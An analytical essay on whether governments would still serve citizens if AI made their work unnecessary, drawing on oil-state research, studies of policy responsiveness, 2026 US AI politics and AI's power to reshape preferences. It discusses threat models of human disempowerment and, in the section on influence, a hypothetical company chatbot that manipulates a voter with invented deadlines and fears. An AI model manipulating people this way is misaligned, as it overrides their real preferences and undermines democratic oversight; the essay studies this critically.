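Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers spend on welfare when they face a credible threat of revolt. This fits the bargaining example and means that oil income alone does not determine how a state treats its people. But rulers would lose this reason to spend if AI made revolt hopeless. Drago and Laine expect that AI would let governments spot nearly every serious threat, and that cheap autonomous drones might defeat an armed uprising. They also note that a ruler who buys off the public can later return to repression.

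The analogy with oil is imperfect. The economist Hazem Beblawi defined a rentier state by three features: foreigners pay the rents, the rents go directly to the state, and only a few people help to generate them. A largely automated economy would have the third feature. But in the United States, for example, the income would first go to private companies, and much of it would come from domestic customers. The government would still have to collect taxes, so it might become more responsive to the owners of AI companies than to the public. A state that owned the AI itself would be much closer to Beblawi's description.

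Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, taxes on companies provided an average of 11.5 percent of government revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30 percent of state revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. A rise in the share from companies would be a warning sign, though it would not show that citizens had lost any influence.

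### What oil did to democracy

If states share power because they need taxpayers, oil wealth should make them less democratic by reducing that need. Ross (2001) tested this in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* with data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. He found that states more reliant on oil exports were less democratic, after accounting for other differences between them.

Ross also tested three explanations. Governments with oil money can tax people lightly and spend generously, which weakens demands for accountability. They can also pay for larger security forces. And growth based on oil may not bring the social and cultural changes that tend to produce democracy. Ross found at least limited support for all three. Only the part about taxes directly concerns a state's need for revenue from its people, and on that point he quotes a sceptic, the political scientist John Waterbury. Waterbury saw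 little evidence that taxation in the Middle East had ever led people to demand accountable government, though heavy taxes had caused revolts.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that comparisons between countries can mislead. Suppose colonial rulers left a country with weak courts. Investors might then avoid every industry except oil, and the country might also become a dictatorship. Oil and dictatorship would occur together even if oil had no effect on politics. Haber and Menaldo instead followed each country over time, with data going back to 1800, and found no resource curse. They concluded that resources had either helped democracy or made no difference in 45 of 53 resource-reliant states.

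Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and allowed the effect of oil to change around 1980. They agreed that there was no strong evidence of a curse before the late 1970s, but found that oil strongly hindered transitions to democracy after about 1980. Countries that produced less than $100 of oil per person a year became democratic at more than twice the rate of those that produced more. Countries that produced less than $500 did so at five times the rate of those above that level.

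They explain that governments did not get most of the oil profits until the 1970s. Before then, a handful of international companies controlled the oil trade and kept most of the profits from oil produced in non-Western countries. Almost all oil exporters in the developing world then seized the companies' assets, and the rest negotiated better terms. Much of the long historical record was also uninformative, because even in 1949 only four countries produced significant amounts of oil.

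Andersen and Ross also rejected the conclusion about the 53 states. Most of these states had become more democratic over time, but states without oil had moved much further, so the 53 states' progress does not show that oil did no harm to democracy.

Companies had pumped oil in several oil-reliant countries for decades, but it seems to have hindered democracy only once the governments received the money. This timing is some of the best evidence that a state's source of income affects how it treats its people. However, other things also changed around 1980. Ten of the 15 most oil-reliant states in Ross's 2001 list are in the Middle East, so part of the effect could come from something else about the region's politics.

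Latin America is an exception to the pattern. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* reports Thad Dunning's finding that oil-rich countries there have been more democratic on average than their neighbours, and that dictatorships with oil were more likely to become democracies. Dunning argues that a government with oil money can help the poor without taxing the rich, who then have less reason to resist democracy. Income from AI might have the same effect if it were large enough and reached the government without heavy taxes on the elite.

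### Norway and the limits of the comparison

Nearly all of this evidence is about whether dictatorships became democracies. In a later review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross likewise concluded that oil makes authoritarian regimes more durable. Whether new income would destroy an existing democracy is a different question, and it is the one people in most rich countries would want answered.

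Norway is the obvious example of a country that stayed democratic after finding oil. When companies discovered oil there, it had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, with honest officials, working courts and a critical press. Its government saved much of the income in a fund now worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 for each Norwegian. Drago and Laine also cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already relatively democratic did not.

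*Natural Resources* (Van der Ploeg, 2011) names Botswana alongside Norway as a country that did well economically from its resources. In 1995 Botswana's exports of minerals other than fuel were worth 35 percent of its GDP, compared with 13 percent for Norway's fuel exports. Botswana was much poorer than Norway, though it had held elections since independence in 1966.

These cases are good evidence that a democracy can survive a large income its citizens did not earn. But Norway still gets most of its revenue from other sources, and Norwegians do most of the country's work. Even a state that got all its revenue from oil would need people for many tasks that highly capable AI could do.

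| What a state needs | Who provides it in an oil state | Who could provide it with highly capable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | The oil industry, and taxpayers to some extent | AI companies and their owners |
| Other goods and services | Citizens and foreign workers | Mostly machines |
| Force | Soldiers and police | Mostly machines |
| Administration | Officials and judges | Mostly machines, where the law allowed it |
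| Obedience | People who comply willingly or fear the police | People under constant machine surveillance |

The evidence from oil probably understates what AI could do in a dictatorship, because even rulers with plenty of oil have had to keep their soldiers loyal. It also suggests that an established democracy can survive when its government stops needing its people in one way, though nobody has observed a democracy whose government stopped needing them in every way.

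### Why pensioners have power

Pensioners are perhaps the best counterexample to the idea that states serve only the people they need. Most do no paid work, so they cannot strike, and spending on them brings the state little revenue. Yet rich democracies spend a large part of their budgets on pensions and healthcare for the old, and politicians are afraid to cut either.

Drago and Laine's account allows for this, because pensioners have votes and tend to use them. Their votes continue to count partly because of law and habit. Officials don't check whether a voter has a job before counting her ballot, and few politicians have ever considered changing this. Many people would also think it disgraceful to abandon the old.

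But pensioners have close ties to people the state does need. Workers, including soldiers, judges and tax officials, expect to retire one day, and many would have to support their parents if pensions stopped. A government that took away pensioners' votes or incomes would make enemies of the people it relies on to carry out its decisions.

These explanations are hard to separate because almost every pensioner has both kinds of protection. People with severe lifelong disabilities are a better test, because many never do paid work. Many governments support them and let them vote, although in the past governments often treated them terribly. Their relatives may explain some of this support, but moral beliefs probably explain a good deal too. Migrant workers, by contrast, usually cannot vote in national elections even when an economy depends on them, so a group's political rights don't simply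 follow from its usefulness.

If AI did most valued work, nearly everyone would be in the pensioners' position, but without working relatives whom the state needed. Their numbers would help them as long as elections decided who governed, since no party could win by promising to abandon almost everybody. But law and habit would have to protect elections with little help from the state's need for people's work. They might do so for a long time, especially if the people in charge had grown up believing in democracy. Pensioners' experience suggests that a large group can keep its power without working, but only while others who do work uphold the rules.

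### Whether property would be safe

People who own land or shares might seem safer than people who live on state payments, because no one has to renew an owner's legal title each year. The courts that protect small owners also protect the rich, who might worry that a government willing to seize small holdings would take large ones next.

Yet legal title can fail, as the history of the oil industry shows. The international oil companies held legal concessions and were among the largest businesses in the world. As oil grew scarce and the exporting countries began to act together, governments repeatedly renegotiated the concessions in their own favour. In the 1970s most of these governments took the companies' assets outright. The contracts had lasted while the companies had bargaining power. People whose work nobody needed would have much less bargaining power than the companies had, though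 those who could vote would have some protection that a foreign company lacks.

Owners can also lose influence without losing their property. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge, who argues that owning capital will not keep people in power during very rapid growth. His example is the English landed aristocracy, which began the Industrial Revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. Many aristocrats kept their estates, so they lost power relative to others but remained fairly comfortable.

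### Whether payments and constitutions would last

A state can stop payments more easily than it can seize property. In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) accepts that a fully automated economy could share its output widely, but he thinks recipients would have little power to resist later cuts because production would no longer depend on their work. He prefers AI that makes people more productive to AI that replaces them, since indispensable people can insist on a share. That would preserve their leverage only where a person working with a machine does better than the machine alone, and highly capable AI would by definition leave few such jobs.

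A constitution could make payments or votes harder to abolish, but how well it protects them depends on what happens to a government that ignores it. *It's the rents, stupid!*, an article about the resource curse, recommends viewing institutions as an equilibrium. On this view, a rule lasts if the people who could break it expect to do better by keeping it.

A state's dependence on its own staff can protect people even after they have lost the power to strike. Suppose they already have the vote, and abolishing it would save the elite 30 units. The elite would now lose only 3.5 units from a strike, but judges would rule against abolishing the vote, officials would refuse to help, and some soldiers might defend the parliament. If the elite expects to lose 40 units from this resistance, it leaves the vote alone. Now suppose machines have replaced most of the officials and soldiers, and the expected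 loss falls to 10 units. The elite would then gain by abolishing the vote. So the vote could survive the automation of farms and factories but be abolished once the state automated its own work.

Divisions within the elite might help to preserve constitutional government. Rival companies, parties and generals have reason to fear one another, and each may prefer a constitution to the risk of losing everything to a rival. But they could agree on courts that protect only the elite. Parliaments and courts existed for centuries in countries where most people could not vote.

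Machines could also enforce a constitution. Drago and Laine observe that software could control what an AI army is permitted to do, whereas human armies rely on social norms. They mainly expect this to give commanders tighter control, but the software could also prevent the army from acting against civilians unless a court and an elected parliament had both approved. People would then have a veto even if no one needed their work. This safeguard would fail if a president could secretly change the software, so independent inspectors would have to be able to check it and would need protection themselves.

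Competition between states would put pressure on any of these safeguards. Kulveit and colleagues warn that countries which insist on human soldiers and officials may fall behind those that don't, and that the more value a country gives up by keeping a restriction, the stronger the incentive to get round it. Drago and Laine make a similar point about taxing AI companies to fund a basic income. The pressure would be weakest on safeguards that require little sacrifice. Counting votes, for example, takes few resources, and requiring court approval before using force at home need not slow an army's response to a foreign attack.

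### Shifting the burden onto the state

Even if the payments were secure, Kulveit and colleagues think that relying on the state to repair the economy could create a new problem. A government funded by people's wages has a reason to care whether they prosper. If it instead collects the income from AI and hands it out, people would lose their economic influence over the state and become economically dependent on it. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because people's economic security would then rest on how well the state served them, just when AI was also weakening the state's reasons to do so.

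In the economy of 100 people, with a labour share of 5 percent and a 30 percent tax on capital income, the 90 people without capital receive about 30 units. Nearly 26 of these, or 85 percent, come from the government, and the ten owners pay the whole tax. The government could therefore stop the payments, taking away most of what the 90 have, without losing any revenue, but it could lose all its revenue if it angered the owners.

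The payments do seem to make the 90 more dependent on the government, but that is not a good argument against redistribution. Without the payments, the 90 would have 4.5 units. They would depend less on the government's generosity, but being poorer would give them no leverage over the state, and they would be far less able to pay for lawyers, newspapers, political parties or a move to another country. Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose progressive taxes on AI revenue, although they expect measures that limit AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps.

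People already depend on the state's courts and police to uphold their contracts and property, so redistribution would add to an existing dependence. A payment that goes to everyone also gives nearly all voters a reason to defend it, much as pensions do now, but this protects the payment only if voters can still remove a government.

How much power a payment gives the government depends on its design. If officials can decide who qualifies, they can punish a critic by stopping her income. They have much less control over her if the law entitles every adult to the same amount and a court can order payment. The government could still cut everyone's payment at once, but it could not easily use the money to divide its opponents.

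Countries face a similar choice about who should own the capital. The income from a public fund would go straight to the state, as oil income does in a rentier state. Norway has managed its oil income well, with institutions that were strong before the money arrived. In a country with weak courts and a ruler who wants to stay in office, giving shares directly to individuals might be safer, because the ruler would have to seize them from millions of owners before spending the income.

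## How far policy follows what voters want

Most of these safeguards depend on voters being able to change what governments do. The right to vote does not formally depend on a person's usefulness, since pensioners have it too. But votes protect people only if policy follows what voters want. How closely does it do so today, while states still need most of their people?

### Responsiveness and congruence

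Political scientists measure whether policy moves when public opinion moves (responsiveness) and whether policy matches what the majority wants (congruence).

Suppose the voters of a town want the council to spend $10 million a year on buses, and it spends $6 million. When they come to want $12 million, it raises spending to $7 million. The council is responsive, since its policy depends on what voters want, but the policy has never matched their preferences. A neighbouring town has a 20-year contract to spend $10 million a year on buses, which happens to be exactly what its voters want. That policy is congruent because it satisfies voters' preferences, but it would stay the same if they changed their minds.

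Researchers often write the relationship as

Policy = α + β × Preferences + e,

where α is a constant, β measures responsiveness and e stands for everything else that affects policy. In the first town β is 0.5, because the council adds half a million dollars for each extra million that voters want. In the second it is zero. A high β does not prove that opinion caused the policy, since a recession can make both voters and ministers want more spending on benefits. Politicians, newspapers and perhaps AI systems also influence what voters want in the first place.

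### Whose opinions predict policy

In *Testing Theories of American Politics*, Gilens and Page (2014) studied whose preferences US policy follows. They used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each about a proposed policy change. Gilens had already estimated support for each change among people at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income, and recorded whether the government made the change within four years. Gilens and Page used the 50th percentile to represent average citizens and the 90th to represent the affluent. They added the positions of interest groups, then estimated how well the views of average citizens, the affluent and interest groups each predicted the outcome when the views of the other two stayed the same.

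Affluent people and organised business groups had a substantial effect on policy, while average citizens had "little or no independent influence". Average citizens often got what they wanted, but in this analysis they got it because the affluent wanted it too.

The affluent in this study are not very rich. A family at the 90th percentile had an income of just over $155,000 in 2022, about what two public school teachers earn in Bakersfield, California (Enns 2026, *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*). Their views were also close to those of people at the 50th percentile. Across the 1,779 questions, the two groups' support had a correlation of 0.94, where 1 would mean that it rose and fell together perfectly. This makes it hard to tell which group officials were listening to. Bashir (2015) argued that the statistical test tended to understate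 the influence of middle-income people.

In *When do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien counted wins and losses in the same data. According to a summary by the Institute for Free Speech, an advocacy group that opposes limits on political spending, the rich and the middle agreed about 90 percent of the time, and the rich won 53 percent of their disagreements. That is roughly 94 wins for the rich and 84 for the middle over two decades. The policies the rich won were not systematically conservative or liberal. However, this count tests congruence, while Gilens and Page tested responsiveness. It also counts a question as a full disagreement even if 51 percent of one group and 49 percent of the other favour a change.

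Two groups can also support proposals at different levels yet rank them in the same order. Suppose 80 percent of the affluent and 65 percent of middle earners favour one proposal, while 40 percent and 25 percent favour another. A government that listened only to the affluent would probably adopt the first and reject the second, as would one that listened only to middle earners. Enns found in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* that policy mostly ends up where it would if officials ignored the affluent and represented middle earners.

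Gilens, in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, objected that this is not enough. He found that the affluent were twice as likely to get the policies they strongly favoured. Enns (2015), in *Reconsidering the Middle*, answered that this result came from 5.1 percent of the data, and that equal treatment would have changed only about 20 outcomes. Those 20 could matter a great deal if one of them was a major tax law. Gilens is right that coincidence gives people little security, just as people had little security under the dictator who happened to share their tastes.

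### A dispute about the statistics

Because the groups usually agree, Gilens looked separately at proposals on which their support differed by more than 10 percentage points. On these proposals, support among the poor hardly predicted policy. Many researchers had considered this separate analysis necessary, but Enns's newest criticism is that its result is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each part of the data disappears when researchers combine the parts.

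| Type of proposal | Support among the poor | Support among the affluent | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affluent keener, less popular | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| Affluent keener, more popular | 50% | 70% | 40% |
| Poor keener, less popular | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Poor keener, more popular | 70% | 50% | 30% |

An extra 20 points of support from the poor goes with a 10-point higher chance of adoption, both among proposals that the affluent like more than the poor do and among those that the poor like more. But when we combine all four rows, the relationship disappears for the poor. The government adopts 30 percent of proposals whether 30, 50 or 70 percent of poor people favour them. For the affluent the relationship remains, with the chance of adoption rising from 20 to 30 to 40 percent as their support rises.

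These numbers fit two different explanations. Officials might listen only to the affluent, whose support perfectly predicts the chance of adoption in this table. Or they might weigh both groups equally, and proposals that the affluent prefer might have a 10-point advantage for some other reason, such as costing less. The table doesn't show which is true, and Enns accepts that Gilens's data cannot show whether officials respond more to some income groups than to others.

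The claim that average citizens have no influence has not held up well, though nobody has shown that they have as much influence as the affluent. Enns found that policy still followed the preferences of the public as a whole after he accounted for business interests and other organised groups. In *The Party or the Purse?*, Lax, Phillips and Zelizer (2019) studied 49 Senate votes and concluded that earlier work had overstated the influence of the affluent and neglected the effect of party. Little of this evidence applies to billionaires, because the surveys include too few of them. Gilens and Page suspect that a tiny group of very rich donors holds much of the influence they detected. The surveys also cannot measure influence over which proposals get discussed.

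Findings from outside the United States also depend on the method. Enns lists Wouter Schakel's study of the Netherlands among those that follow Gilens's approach and find policy much closer to what the affluent want. By contrast, a comparative study of rich democracies, which also examined who gains and loses from taxes and benefits, found that these policies largely serve the middle class, whose power over them has been stable even as market incomes have become more unequal. The rich had little influence on redistribution beyond what their part in governing coalitions would predict. But the middle class also does much of the work and pays much of the tax in these countries, so the study cannot show how much of its power comes from votes.

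The 0.94 correlation might not last either. A two-teacher household at the 90th percentile of income and a middle-income family both live mainly on wages, so they have similar reasons to care about schools, jobs and prices. If AI divided people into those who lived on capital and those who lived on state payments, the two groups would probably disagree much more, starting with how much to tax capital. Average citizens could no longer rely on the affluent wanting the same things, and would need independent influence, which has been hard to measure in these studies.

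### What Congress did about AI

AI policy is a more recent test, and public opinion on it is fairly clear. In September 2025, 80 percent of US adults told Gallup that the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). Pew found that Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to be more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Agreeing with a principle is easier than supporting a particular bill, but a highly responsive government would probably have passed some national rules. As of December 2026, there was still no comprehensive federal AI law (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

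The most lopsided decision came on 1 July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes it as a fight that tech companies lost. The result matched public opinion, but few voters follow the clauses of budget bills, and the moratorium would have taken power from state officials in both parties. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that governors of both parties asked Congress in November 2026 to preserve that power in any national framework. Agreement among elites therefore seems a better explanation than pressure from voters, but confidence in this is only moderate because governors also have to win elections.

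Senators were also less settled than the 99 votes suggest. Within five months, Republican lawmakers were trying again to block state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). President Trump then acted without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, sought comment on a statement that federal rules override conflicting state AI laws. None of these is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out.

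Public preference explains these moves poorly, because most people wanted more rules. The industry had asked for a single national standard, and its billionaires had spent heavily to win the president's favour. Lobbying could well explain the moves, but the president may simply agree with the industry, and the public record is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

In September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies reached a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, with no legal means of enforcing them. A voluntary agreement contains only what its signatories will accept, so elite agreement almost certainly explains the accord's terms. Public anger may explain why the signatories wanted an accord.

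### Why a popular law can fail

The American system makes it easier to stop a law than to pass one. A bill needs both chambers of Congress, usually 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and either the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto. After the 2026 midterms, Democrats held 56 Senate seats. If all 56 supported a bill that 80 percent of the public wanted, they would still need four Republicans and the president's support. An industry that opposed the bill could block it by keeping either 41 senators or the president on its side.

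Blocking a law is easier than passing one, so lobbying has more effect than the number of politicians it persuades would suggest, as long as the industry prefers the existing law. This worked against the industry when companies wanted Congress to override the states, because they then needed to get a new law passed.

The main House bill shows how an election can matter despite these obstacles. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft came from Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. The version they introduced in July covered only developers who train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it would have barred states from adding requirements on matters such as audits and incident reports. Two weeks after the midterms, Trahan published an outline that would keep stricter state laws and override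 only weaker ones. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not accepted the changes.

The timing suggests that the Democrats' victory led to the change, because Trahan needed Republican help less than before. But voters had many reasons to elect Democrats, so the change may owe more to which party won than to what voters thought about AI. The outline is also not yet law.

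### What the states did

States have passed many more AI laws than Congress. A trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. In January 2026, a California law on the safety of the most advanced models and an Illinois law against discriminatory uses of AI in employment took effect. Connecticut Governor Ned Lamont signed a broad AI law in 2026 after the same trade group asked him to veto it.

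Public preference could plausibly explain these laws, and in Connecticut at least, lobbying failed to stop one. But Democrats governed all three states, so the laws may reflect the views of one party's politicians as much as those of the public. Interest in regulation extends beyond Democrats, though. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, withdrew a bill earlier in 2026 that would require AI companies to publish safety protocols, and he plans to reintroduce it.

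Colorado, which also had a Democratic governor, went the other way. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had sued over the state's 2024 AI Act. Before any court ruled, Colorado replaced the act with a law based on notices. The privacy group EPIC says the new law removes "many important safety and testing requirements". Pressure from companies and the federal government seems the best explanation, although the original law could have had faults that its supporters wanted to fix.

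### What campaign money bought

AI companies and their investors also spent heavily on the 2026 elections, through two opposing networks of political committees. Leading the Future, which favours light federal regulation, had raised $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Benjamin Horowitz, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Public First Action, which wants more oversight, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

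NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and that 41 of its 48 candidates won seats in Congress. Public First spent over $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. Many of Leading the Future's candidates ran in safe seats and would have won anyway, so its higher success rate is weak evidence that its spending had more effect. To judge that, we would need to know how each group's candidates would have done without the money.

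The clearest contest between Leading the Future and Public First was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Bores lost even though his side spent more. After the result, OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million. The employees had this influence because OpenAI needed their work.

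Campaign spending also failed to guarantee that candidates would agree with their funders. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida but supported state AI rules that the network's funders opposed. According to Gold, one of the network's advertisements for a Texas candidate never mentioned AI, only "promoting American technology investment". Perhaps the network doubted that its position on AI would win votes. Donors may still gain access to lawmakers, which would help them weaken a bill later, but nobody can judge that until the new Congress votes.

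Public First's victories are also ambiguous evidence of public influence. Most voters favoured regulation, but so did Anthropic, a large AI company that could pay for advertising. If Anthropic stopped supporting regulation, those voters would hold the same opinions but have far less help electing candidates.

### The midterm elections

Voters had the most direct effect on data centres, the buildings that house AI's computers. The polling firm Redbud Consulting tracked 47 local referendums in 12 states, and voters approved restrictions in 44 of the 45 where counting was complete, according to the Associated Press' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections*. Other trackers, using different definitions, counted 41 measures in 10 states, and voters rejected restrictions in one. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* reports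 that some measures were bans or pauses and others only advised officials to act.

Public preference is the best explanation for these referendum results, since voters decided them directly. The results may not be typical of the country, because referendums tend to happen where opponents have already organised. However, in the Associated Press's survey, about three-quarters of voters nationwide said they opposed a new data centre in their community.

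Much of this opposition is to the data centres themselves rather than to AI. The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports a survey of 1,000 adults, most of whom opposed data centres in their communities. Asked why, 28 percent mentioned environmental harm, 15 percent noise and other effects on their quality of life, and 13 percent distrust of AI or the industry.

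It is less clear whether the issue helped Democrats win Congress. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23 percent of voters in NBC's exit poll called data centres crucial to their vote and another 33 percent called them a major factor. The researchers in The Conversation found that opponents of data centres were more likely to favour Democrats, even after they accounted for party, ideology and demographics. But people who had already decided to vote Democratic may have adopted the party's view of data centres. The Associated Press found that corruption and the cost of living mattered to far more voters.

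*How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026) cites a Newsweek analysis which found that the strongest supporters of data centres in Congress were the most likely to lose their seats. This could easily reflect party more than policy, because Republicans lost almost everywhere that year and a Republican president was promoting data centres. The issue probably helped Democrats in some close races, but no published evidence shows that it decided who controls Congress.

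There is better evidence that voters influenced politicians before the election. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had called his state "the epicenter of AI development", but as opposition grew he announced that it would stop issuing permits for data centres. In Wisconsin, the Democratic candidate for governor, David Crowley, opposed a pause on construction, then supported one after his Republican opponent attacked him for opposing it. Crowley won and Abbott lost, but both had moved towards public opinion because they feared losing, which is how responsiveness should work.

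Abbott's announcement changed less than it seemed to, at least at first. The advocacy group Public Citizen found that Texas was still issuing some permits, and the state then shut down its automatic system. If no group had checked, Abbott might have satisfied voters with the announcement alone.

The local votes matter because companies need sites for their computers. Suppose a site in Ohio would earn a company $50 million a year more than its next-best site, in Indiana. The Ohio town could demand payments or conditions costing up to $50 million a year before the company went elsewhere. If the difference were only $1 million, the town could demand no more than that, however angry its voters were. But if every possible town refused, the company would lose the whole project. Analysts quoted by Free Press Journal expect some projects to move to other states. Days after the election, Trump threatened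 to penalise American companies that build data centres abroad. Doing so would take away one of the companies' alternatives, so a refusal by American towns would cost them more.

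## When AI changes what people want

A company that cannot get a town's permission for a data centre can offer better terms or build somewhere else. It can also try to change what the town's voters want. If that works, the council approves the data centre, the voters are content, and a political scientist studying the town would find that policy followed public opinion closely.

### How outcomes can match preferences that do not limit them

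The general argument has four steps:

1. Markets and elections turn people's preferences into outcomes.
2. AI systems affect what people prefer, by talking with them and by choosing what they read and watch.
3. Whoever controls those systems can therefore change an outcome by first changing people's preferences.
4. The more completely they can do this, the less people's preferences limit them, even though outcomes still match those preferences.

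Take a town whose council spends exactly what voters want on buses. Let P₀ be what voters would want if nobody set out to influence them, T what an influencer would like them to want, and m the strength of the influence, from 0 to 1. Voters end up wanting

P = (1 − m)P₀ + mT.

The table assumes that P₀ is $10 million a year and T is $2 million.

| Strength of influence (m) | What voters want and get | Extra spending if P₀ had been $1 million higher |
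|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 million | $1 million |
| 0.5 | $6 million | $0.5 million |
| 1 | $2 million | Nothing |

Voters get what they want in every row, so researchers comparing policy with opinion would find a perfect match. But in the last row, the town would spend $2 million no matter what its voters originally wanted.

If a company can pay to change voters' minds, their preferences constrain it only when changing them costs more than the company would gain. Suppose a cut in bus services is worth $5 million to a taxi company, which must change 1,000 votes to get it. If each vote costs $10,000 to change, the company would have to spend $10 million, so it gives up. If AI lowers the cost to $100 per vote, the company can get the cut for $100,000.

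### Parents and a five-year-old

Jan Kulveit compares people dealing with far more capable AI to a five-year-old dealing with her parents. Parents can usually change what a small child wants. They sometimes use threats or tricks, but often they only need to point out a consequence or show her something new. She also gets most of her understanding of the world from them, so a child of Christian parents will probably believe in God.

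Suppose the parents want to spend Saturday at the beach and their daughter wants to go to the zoo. They talk about sandcastles until she asks for the beach, and then they take her there. All four steps of the argument hold and she gets what she asked for, but her original wish makes no difference to where the family goes.

Parents can shape some of what a child wants, but few can talk a five-year-old into wanting to go to bed, so they have to insist or give in. How much influence they have therefore depends on the preference. Influence is probably weakest where people know what they want from their own bodies or experience, and strongest where they rely on what others tell them. Adults know from experience whether they are cold or lonely, but few have any experience of what a tax on capital does. If AI influences adults in the way parents influence children, it might have most influence over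 the kind of question that decides who controls an automated economy.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. Most parents love their children and want them to grow up and think for themselves, and the gap in ability closes within about 15 years. A company that owns an AI system may have no such wish for its users, and the gap between people and AI might widen. Adults can also consult many people and systems that disagree, whereas a small child has few sources besides her family.

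Many countries have laws that protect children from some kinds of influence, such as limits on advertising to them. Adults might need similar protection if AI could change their minds as easily as parents change a child's. But someone would have to decide which influences adults may encounter, and a government with that power could use it to shape public opinion.

### Endogenous and adaptive preferences

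Economists usually take preferences as given and ask how well an economy satisfies them. Samuel Bowles argued in a 1998 article that this leaves out how markets and other institutions affect people's tastes and values. Preferences are endogenous if they depend on the system that is supposed to respond to them. For example, if a town cuts its bus services, people buy cars, and ten years later they want to spend less on buses, so the cut has helped produce the public opinion that supports it.

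A person forms an adaptive preference by adjusting to limited options. The philosopher Jon Elster's example is the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster asked why anyone should count the fox's lack of interest as a reason not to give him grapes. Similarly, a woman who cannot afford a car might decide she never much liked going out.

Nobody has to intend either kind of change. If people lost influence over the economy and the state, some might stop wanting it. Their satisfaction in surveys could then rise even as their influence shrank. AI could encourage this loss of interest by offering pleasant alternatives.

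### Informing, persuading, manipulating and coercing

Deliberate influence takes several forms. Imagine that the company with the data centre has a chatbot, which talks to a voter before a referendum.

| Kind of influence | What the chatbot does | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | Gives her true and relevant facts, including ones that count against the company | Her beliefs |
| Persuading | Openly argues for the data centre and gives reasons | Her beliefs, or how much weight she gives to each consideration |
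| Manipulating | Invents a deadline, or plays on her fear of losing her friends | Her preference, in a way she would probably reject if she noticed it |
| Coercing | Threatens to have her sacked if she votes no | Her options |

Coercion doesn't change what a person wants. The coerced voter still opposes the data centre and would say so in an anonymous poll, whereas a successfully manipulated voter would say she supports it. Manipulation therefore fits the four-step argument better than coercion, and it is harder to detect.

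The boundaries are not sharp, and philosophers disagree about how to define manipulation. A chatbot can mislead the voter without making a false statement, by describing the new jobs and not mentioning the water supply. It might also believe its own false claims, in whatever sense a chatbot believes things, and misinform her without anyone meaning to deceive her.

### Ideas that no longer need people

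Kulveit and colleagues make a broader argument about culture, which they define to include beliefs, practices and values as well as art. They treat ideas as competing to spread. An idea can spread because it helps the people who hold it, as recipes and currency do, or because it exploits their psychological weaknesses. Until now, ideas have needed people to survive. An idea that ruined the people who held it tended to disappear, because their communities lost out to others.

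An idea that spreads only through its followers will die out if it ruins too many of them. Suppose that each year, every two followers who escape ruin convert one new person. If the idea ruins a third of its followers each year, 900 become 600, who convert 300 more, so the number holds steady. If it ruins 80 percent, 1,000 become 200, who convert 100, leaving 300 in total, and the idea soon dies out. But if chatbots also convert 700 people a year, however few followers remain, the idea can keep 1,000 followers indefinitely while ruining 800 people a year.

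AI could also speed up the process by testing many versions of an idea and spreading the most effective. People learned to distrust spam slowly, and they would have less time to learn to resist these ideas.

The old limit gave people little protection, as Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge. In the twentieth century, several ideologies led to millions of deaths before they collapsed. Chatbots, too, can spread ideas only as long as somebody chooses to supply the computers and electricity. The argument is strongest for a future in which AI systems earn enough to cover their own costs, or in which their owners profit from the effects of those ideas on other people.

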